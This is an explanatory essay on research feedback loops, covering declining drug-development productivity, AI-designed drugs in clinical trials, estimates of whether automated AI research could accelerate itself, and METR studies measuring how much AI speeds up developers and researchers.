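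Most of the fall came in a burst after January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Biocompare's *Cutting the Cost of Sequencing* gives the institute's figures for a million bases, the "letters" of DNA, as about $1,000 in 2004 and $0.10 in 2011, so the cost halved roughly every six months. A $500 genome in 2022 is about half a cent per million bases, because the institute assumes that the machines read each base 30 times. From 2011 to 2022 the cost therefore halved only about every two and a half years, more slowly than Moore's law. The figures leave out most of the work of assembling and interpreting the sequence, so the cost of a usable result probably fell by less.

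### Why more money brought fewer drugs

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Scannell reconsiders in an interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*.

The paper called one of them the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with every good old one, as if a new song had to beat the whole Beatles catalogue and the old records were almost free. After a drug's patent expires, generic copies often end up selling for about a tenth of the original price. Generics have grown from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. Companies therefore move to diseases that researchers have had less success in treating. Each successful drug makes the next one less worthwhile to develop, and this feedback slows progress.

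Regulators have also become more cautious. The United States tightened its rules in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and governments added requirements after later drug scandals and rarely removed them. Scannell now thinks the paper's label for this cause, the "cautious regulator", puts too much blame on regulators for caution that society as a whole wanted. Few people would accept a return to the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today.

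A third cause was a habit of trying to solve problems by spending more, which companies could afford because research was so profitable. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending. Research spending now exceeds profits, and Scannell thinks the habit has weakened since returns began to fall around 2000.

The remaining cause was a "basic research–brute force" bias, in which companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would raise the odds of a drug working in people.

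Competition from generics, stricter regulation and overspending would have reduced the number of drugs per dollar even if the new tools had worked perfectly. Eroom's law therefore doesn't show that the tools were useless, and without them the decline might have been steeper. Only the brute-force bias implies that the tools helped less than their makers expected. Nobody has measured how much of the decline each cause explains.

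### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley built a model that shows how a thousandfold gain in a tool could make so little difference. In it, every possible drug has two scores, one for how well it does in a laboratory test and one for how well it would do in patients. Researchers see only the laboratory score and develop the drugs that score highest. The correlation between the two scores is the test's predictive validity. At 1, the test ranks drugs exactly as patients' results would, and at 0 it does no better than chance.

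Testing more compounds lets researchers be choosier. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work in patients. The model then gives these results:

| Correlation between test and patients | Candidates tested for each one chosen | Share of chosen drugs that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 10,000 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3.0% |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps more than testing ten times as many compounds. When the correlation is only 0.1, extra testing does almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley find that a 0.1 change in correlation outweighs a tenfold change in the number of compounds tested over much of the range they studied, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold change. They suggest that most people in the industry would consider such a difference too small to notice.

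In one example, a tenth of candidates would work in patients, and each laboratory test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, researchers screen 14 candidates for every good drug they find. With two successive tests at 0.7 they screen 33, and with three at 0.6 they screen 70. The single good test also lets through a smaller share of drugs that will fail. Adding weak tests is a poor substitute for one good test because each added test rejects some of the good drugs.

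Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average validity of the tests in use has fallen over time, and that this fall cancelled out the gains in speed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted patients' responses well, so researchers used them to find good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to keep using the models. The companies moved on to diseases that have poor models, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers.

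This account is plausible, but the model shows only that a small fall in validity could explain Eroom's law. To measure a test's validity directly, researchers would have to give many drugs to patients, including drugs that failed the test, and nobody can do that. The account does explain why companies didn't fix the problem. A company that pays for a better disease model reveals what it has learned when it publishes its first results in patients, and competitors can then pursue the same biological target without paying for the model.

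It also suggests that drugs may have become harder to find because researchers lack a cheap way to tell which candidates work, rather than because candidates are scarce. Plenty of compounds and targets remain untried, and by 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials.

### The break around 2010

The decline stopped around 2010, as Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). Scannell describes what followed as a modest upturn, but in the more recent interview with Lubroth he says that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since then. Any recovery is small compared with the hundredfold fall before it.

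Some of the improvement comes from a change in what companies develop. They have roughly doubled the number of drugs approved each year, but the average new drug is for fewer patients, partly because more new drugs treat rare diseases. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the right patients and build laboratory models that predict their responses fairly well. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases that have many causes. Sequencing therefore seems to have helped where it raised predictive validity. But drugs take over a decade to develop, so the 2008 drop in the cost of sequencing can hardly have caused a break in 2010, and earlier genetic research is a more likely cause.

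Pammolli and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, found separate signs of recovery in more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017. At every stage of human testing, a smaller share of projects failed in the later years, and companies took less time to identify the ones they should stop. Stopping failures early saves a lot of money because they account for about 75% of the cost of developing drugs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review.

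### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI is the latest of these tools, and so far it has been better at designing molecules than at predicting whether they will help patients. Human trials have three phases. Phase I checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for an effect in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III tests for that effect in hundreds or thousands.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of drugs from companies built around AI succeeded in Phase I. The review *Redefining drug discovery* reports that this was 21 of 24 drugs by the end of 2023, compared with a historical industry rate of 40% to 65%. The AI drugs' success rate in Phase II was about 40%, close to the historical average, although BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes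 a lower current industry rate of 29%.

This pattern would make sense if AI helped more with chemistry than with biology. A drug's safety and its ability to reach the right part of the body depend largely on the molecule, but whether it helps patients depends on whether the researchers chose the right target.

The numbers are too small to settle the matter. The Phase II rate comes from only 10 trials, and 4 successes in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The Phase I gain may also be smaller than it looks. The FDA puts the share of drugs that pass Phase I at about 70%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, some researchers attribute part of the gain to AI companies choosing well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework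 for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies also supply much of the data themselves and disagree about what counts as "AI-discovered".

Even if the Phase I gain is real, it saves less than it seems to. Raising the pass rate from 50% to 85% sends 1.7 times as many drugs to Phase II, but if later pass rates don't change, companies still have to run just as many Phase II and Phase III trials for each approved drug.

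We can also learn little about current AI from these results. Drugs that finished a trial by the end of 2023 were designed by about 2022, before much of the recent progress in AI. Slow trials delay evidence about new tools as well as the drugs themselves.

More recent trials have added only a little to the record. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 117 drugs developed with AI had entered human trials and 60 of them had completed Phase I. By October 2026, none had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but some dispute that it counts as an AI drug because its developers relied heavily on physics-based simulation.

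### Time saved and time left

AI has shortened the work before clinical trials. The developers of rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, used AI to choose its target and design the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that they went from target to drug candidate in 18 months, when three to four years is normal. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, lung function improved more at higher doses, a promising result that a larger trial would need to confirm.

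Trials take much longer than that. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for the three phases combined, including the cost of failures. Saving two years before trials begin shortens the total from about 14.3 years to 12.3, or by 14%. Even if finding a candidate took no time, the total would fall by only about a quarter, because trials take up the rest.

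Trials can be much faster when patients recover quickly. In September 2026 Chinese regulators conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug. According to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, its developers used AI to narrow more than 100 candidates down to nine within days, and six of the nine performed well in laboratory tests. They finished clinical trials three and a half years after discovering the candidate. AI helped, but the trials could also be short because a patient with mild COVID-19 gets better or worse within days or weeks. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug has to follow patients for much longer to see whether their decline has slowed.

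AI could also replace some of the testing. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, that simulates how patients will respond to a drug. The company gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is encouraging but short. A reliable simulation would be very valuable because the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials and only around 12% of candidates win approval. For now, most investment in AI for drug discovery goes into designing molecules.

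Scannell's main doubt about such systems is that developers must train them on existing data. Feeding AI with data from poor biological models, he told Lubroth, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second." He is more optimistic about companies that start with data from people or human tissue and then use AI to collect and analyse more of it. Past trials offer another source of data, but a model's training data may already include their results. The safest check is to forecast trial results in advance and wait for the trials to finish, so improving the simulation also takes years.

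The same problem arises in any feedback loop where each improvement must wait for a physical test. Suppose each round of tests takes six years, and researchers learn enough from it to make their next products 20% better. Progress is then about 3% a year, even if AI does all the work between rounds instantly. Running more tests at once doesn't make the next round start sooner, as with trial wafers in a chip factory.

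A slow test does much less harm when researchers don't need its result to continue. Chemists can make a molecule bind more tightly to its target without waiting for a trial, just as engineers can start designing the next chip while a factory makes the previous one. But if the chemists have the wrong target, they may find out only in Phase II, and all the work on the molecule will have been wasted.

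## AI software that improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips

Researchers can test many changes to an AI training method within days, with no delay comparable to a clinical trial or the three-month wait for wafers. A developer can then use an improved AI system in the next round of research almost immediately. This makes AI software research the feedback loop in AI most likely to speed up within months, if any can.

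AI software can speed up its own improvement by raising algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. When efficiency doubles, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or train better ones, which then look for further gains. Efficiency has already been rising quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

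Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. Progress would presumably jump once AI systems reached that level, but it would keep accelerating only if each gain in efficiency brought the next one sooner.

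### Estimates of the returns to research

If AI does all the research and AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, progress speeds up when the returns to research, r, are above 1. The best data on r come from computer chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure the playing strength of each new version. An engine plays better with more computing time, so they could convert gains in strength into savings in computation. They measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project ran each day.

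An estimate from 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024 put r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value at or above it. The estimate of λ, the exponent for duplicated work, was 0.39, so doubling the number of tests made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

A cruder method is to divide the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55% a year, by that of the number of tests, 23% a year. This gives a very different r of 2.4, but it is reliable only if both have grown steadily for a long time. According to the fitted formula, Stockfish was still in an early, fast phase, and its efficiency growth would eventually have slowed to about 19% a year if tests had kept growing at the same pace. Most estimates of r for AI also depend on comparing average growth rates, so they could contain the same error.

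For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing research. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r and used these figures to narrow it:

| Software | Period | Improvement in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
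| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

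Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it depends on a weakly supported two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues inferred that figure from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, puts more weight on chess than on the other four. The r of 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software lies between the figures for chess and computer vision.

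The figures also measure different things. The loop depends on reducing the compute needed to run an AI researcher, but the computer vision figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how many attempts a system needs to learn a task. More efficient training helps only to the extent that developers can use it to get more or better AI researchers.

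Eth and Davidson compared the speed of software progress in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the estimates to language models. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, the central estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1. Chan and colleagues quote these estimates as ranging from 1.2 to 1.9.

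Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research effort based on OpenAI's spending between 2022 and 2025. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing power weighted at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Combined with their assumption that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, this gives an r of about 0.96.

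That result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and the higher ones include improvements made after a model's initial training. A 3.5-fold gain would give an r of about 1.1, and a 10-fold gain would give 2. The measure of effort is also too narrow, because OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill point out that research effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

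Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the evidence is also compatible with an r slightly below 1, in which case progress would slow down. r is close enough to 1 that a modest bottleneck could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

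### Whether AI researchers would need more chips for experiments

AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips also have to share experiment compute, the computing power for trial runs and tests. Their progress depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. They might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones, but they may eventually have to test an idea on a large model.

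Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, using the choices of the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over this period while researchers' pay rose. If one can easily replace the other, companies should have shifted their spending strongly towards computing.

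The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that when the price of computing halved relative to researchers' pay, companies used about six times as much computing per researcher. At that elasticity, a shortage of chips would not stop the loop, and progress would accelerate if r were above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest current models. Their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

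The same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to pay, and a company responds by using six times as much per researcher. Its spending on computing triples relative to pay, so it seems to be replacing people with cheaper computing. But suppose the largest models also grow tenfold. An experiment of that size now costs five times as much relative to pay, and the company can run only 0.6 times as many per researcher. It has tripled its relative spending on experiments even though each one became more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

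The version based on raw computing power has better data. But taking the size of models into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of full-size experiments every year, although that number is one of the things they wanted to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and training compute and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham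 and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

An elasticity of exactly 1 is the case between these two. Ho and Whitfill then multiply r by labour's share of research spending, about a third, so r would have to exceed about 3 for progress to accelerate. All their estimates of r are lower than that.

Software progress could speed up a lot even if computing power is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make progress about 30 times as fast, assuming an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 between labour and computing power. This limit is very sensitive to the assumptions. If labour and computing power start with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 allows only a twofold speed-up. Keeping the elasticity at 0.83 but weighting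 computing power at two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, lowers the limit from 30-fold to about eightfold. In each case the speed-up would fade as ideas got harder to find.

Defenders of the loop reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many test models of a given capability. Neither input then limits the other, and progress again accelerates only if r is above 1.

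Better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more tests if researchers can keep learning from test models of a fixed capability, because each test then needs less computing power. If tests must use as much computing power as the newest model, as Whitfill and Wu assume, better algorithms make that model more capable but don't increase the number of tests the chips can run. The largest models would at least stop growing on a fixed stock of chips, so the number of full-size tests would stay the same rather than fall.

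The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can extrapolate from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. If their ability to extrapolate stays constant, research is faster but the condition for acceleration doesn't change. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, their work would be replacing experiment compute. Chan and colleagues note that developers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but say there is too little data to tell how far this can go.

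Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test that would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. This would be far more informative than another analysis of company spending, but testing ideas on the largest models would be very expensive.

### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips, because developers made it while their computing power was growing. Some new methods save little computing power on a small model and a great deal on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the gain in language models came from such methods. According to its estimates, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the efficiency of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and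 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over a decade, these rates amount to gains of about 60-fold and 9,500-fold.

A developer that stopped adding chips would lose one source of these gains. Each increase in scale makes old methods more valuable and gives researchers new ones to find. At a fixed scale, researchers could still look for methods that suit it, but they would gradually run out of easy ones to find.

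This lowers the estimates of r. Putting the 2.5-fold rate into Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI gives an r of about 0.8, and the 1.5-fold rate gives 0.35. The estimate of 0.35 is probably too low for a leading developer, since a fixed stock of chips can still be very large. That estimate also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, which have become more important since 2024.

Scale dependence also makes the problem of experiments worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that a method that matters a lot for large models may look unimpressive in a small test. Researchers with only enough chips for small tests might discard it.

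Improvements made after pretraining may depend less on scale. Chan and colleagues note that developers can use them to keep improving the same model without another large pretraining run. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, 10-fold a year, covers the whole process of making a model, not just pretraining.

However, finding ways to improve an existing model also takes experiments, and developers had more chips for those every year. The higher estimates therefore don't show how much progress a fixed stock of chips would have allowed.

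In its discussion of the chess estimate, Epoch AI raised the broader problem that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, which may mean researchers needed the better hardware to explore new algorithms. Separating the effects of the two would require a long period without new chips, which no leading developer has gone through.

### How many AI researchers can work at once

Even with enough computing power for every experiment, some research steps have to happen one after another, as with trial wafers and drug trials. The one-technology formula leaves this out, so it allows any amount of progress in any period, however short, given enough researchers. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of an excellent AI researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

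The economist Philip Trammell builds a theory on this objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In AI research, an example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

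At any given time, then, there is a parallelization limit, the most research effort that can usefully go into a problem at once. Historically there were too few researchers for this limit to matter much, in Trammell's view. Automation could change that by increasing their number very quickly. What happens next depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
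- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself advances, progress still accelerates, only less quickly.
- If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

The one-technology formula can illustrate how small the differences between these cases might be. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that r is 1.25, and every doubling of efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that the parallelization limit holds progress back from the start:

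| Rise in the number who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes 12 months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4 months | Progress accelerates as if there were no limit |
| 87% | 6.4 months | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 74% | 12 months | Growth is steady |

Below 74%, growth fades. Nobody has measured this quantity for AI research, and telling 87% from 74% would take very good data.

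One reason Trammell gives for the limit is that some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but can't shorten each run indefinitely. Chan and colleagues report that the longest runs take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that need less training.

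The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. They have some advantages over people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their records directly. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the limit a great deal when AI takes over from human researchers, but only once. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

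Trammell concludes only that an r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion. He doesn't conclude that the limit will prevent one, since AI researchers may become more perceptive as well as more numerous, and developers could eventually train them to think in more varied ways than any human team. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion in this model, as long as chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

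Duplicated work can also greatly delay an acceleration, even without a strict limit. Suppose r is 1.5, AI does all the research, and efficiency initially triples every year. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, progress becomes ten times as fast as it was at the start after about 1.8 years and a 150-fold gain in efficiency. If doubling them makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, as in the chess data, the same speedup takes about 6.3 years and a roughly 45-million-fold gain. Software could easily reach a ceiling on efficiency before then.

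Chan and colleagues assume the figure of 2.6, according to an essay by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. It implies that researchers become more productive as their number grows, rather than duplicating one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the data are only enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, not each one separately. A reasonable estimate of r can therefore come with a poor forecast of how soon anything would happen.

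### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Naam made a broader case against rapid self-improvement in two essays on the blog Noahpinion. In the first, from September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Naam calls the higher estimate tentative and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

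Part of the evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models perform on internal research tasks. They succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from general benchmarks would have suggested four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Some gap was expected because the tasks differ, but this one is very large.

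OpenAI's gains from AI also grew much more slowly than its use of AI. Naam reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. At that rate, each doubling in the use of AI goes with about 7% more experiments.

These numbers are good evidence against the loop already running away, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation. While people still have to fix the AI's mistakes, human attention limits progress, and extra AI work adds little. That limit could disappear quite suddenly once the AI no longer needed this help. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of progress, since it depends on how many chips are available, and better researchers might run fewer experiments and learn more from each. Chan and colleagues agree that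 the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

Naam replies, correctly, that full automation doesn't remove diminishing returns, but the estimates of r already account for ideas getting harder to find. Showing that a fully automated loop would fizzle requires evidence that r is below 1 or that something besides human labour would hold research back.

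In the second essay, from October 2026, Naam looks for such evidence in experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. Extra agents speed up work on many separate problems but help much less with problems too hard for one agent. In the clearest experiments with larger teams, Naam finds that gains on hard problems were at best roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents added the same amount. In some cases the gains shrank with each tenfold increase or stopped.

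If research output grew only logarithmically with the number of agents, the loop would fail whenever ideas got harder to find at roughly the usual rate. Weak power laws are not much better. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents, and at a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many.

But a flattening curve of test scores doesn't by itself show a limit on research, because research output need not flatten with the score. Suppose every tenfold increase in agents adds five points to a score, and each point makes research 9% more productive. The score then rises logarithmically with the number of agents, while research productivity rises by 54% for each tenfold increase, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.19. Those returns are still low, so the loop could accelerate only if ideas got harder to find very slowly.

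A large team of agents has also produced at least one major result. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run with around 10,000 agents working in parallel. Naam accepts that this is impressive but points out that one can't tell from the number of agents how much each contributed. Mathematics also suits this kind of work unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without a training run.

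The best reply to Naam is that experiments with more copies of the same model leave out how better software also makes the AI systems doing the research more capable. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects, with better technology increasing the amount of AI labour that each chip supplies and reducing the share of research tasks that only people can do.

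The second effect can keep human work from becoming a bottleneck, but only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking as AI labour grows. More copies of the same AI system would never shrink that share, but more capable systems might. However, the model assumes that experiment compute doesn't run short, so it addresses Naam's point about numbers but not Whitfill and Wu's about chips.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Fixing the time lets researchers measure the inefficiency of working in parallel separately from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They could then repeat the experiment with better coordination tools and more capable models to see whether the number of agents that can usefully work together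 rises as quickly as the number the chips can run.

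## How much AI now speeds up AI research: trials and the record at Anthropic

The strength of the software loop depends on how much more research an AI company gets done when its AI improves. The cleanest way to measure this is to randomly assign which tasks people may do with AI and compare the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has run two such trials with software developers. AI research involves more than programming, but AI researchers spend much of their time writing code.

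### Two trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between people's beliefs and the measured times still matters, because most later evidence comes from people's own estimates.

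METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to take part. Developers' time was also hard to record, since they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

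Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer keeps half of the 60% tasks out of the trial, the measured average falls to 27%. If the developer keeps all of them out, it falls to 10%. The more useful AI becomes, the more of the time saved a trial of this kind is likely to miss, and METR thinks its second set of results is probably a lower bound.

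### What people report about their own work

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. In *Measuring the self-reported impact of early-2026 AI on technical worker productivity*, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

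Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they would probably never have built it, and the project may hardly benefit. Value is the better measure for a feedback loop in research.

Even the value figures are probably too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

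Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model in April 2026, put the productivity gain at about fourfold, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

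*My picture of the present in AI*, which predates Mythos Preview, gives a lower estimate. It suggests that AI sped up engineering 1.6-fold but AI progress as a whole only about 1.15-fold. The difference is plausible, since faster engineers still have to wait for computing power and decide what to build.

Anthropic had also used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, which METR (2026) reviewed in May. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

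### What agents achieve alone

Surveys and trials with developers measure people working with AI. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon to measure AI agents working without people. On many research problems, a company achieves more with a small budget by spending it on agents, and more with a large budget by spending it on people. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same amount.

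METR tested the idea in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. In March 2026 the record was about 86 seconds. The training runs are tiny compared with those for commercial models, but researchers have since widely adopted Muon, a training method invented for the contest.

From interviews with two of the most successful contestants, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then ran six agents, starting from the March record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

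After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000. Paying people $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%, so even the best agents were cheaper than people only for improvements up to about that size.

METR could have run the agents more efficiently, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. But cheaper experiments would probably not have let the agents find larger improvements. The study also provides little evidence about people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

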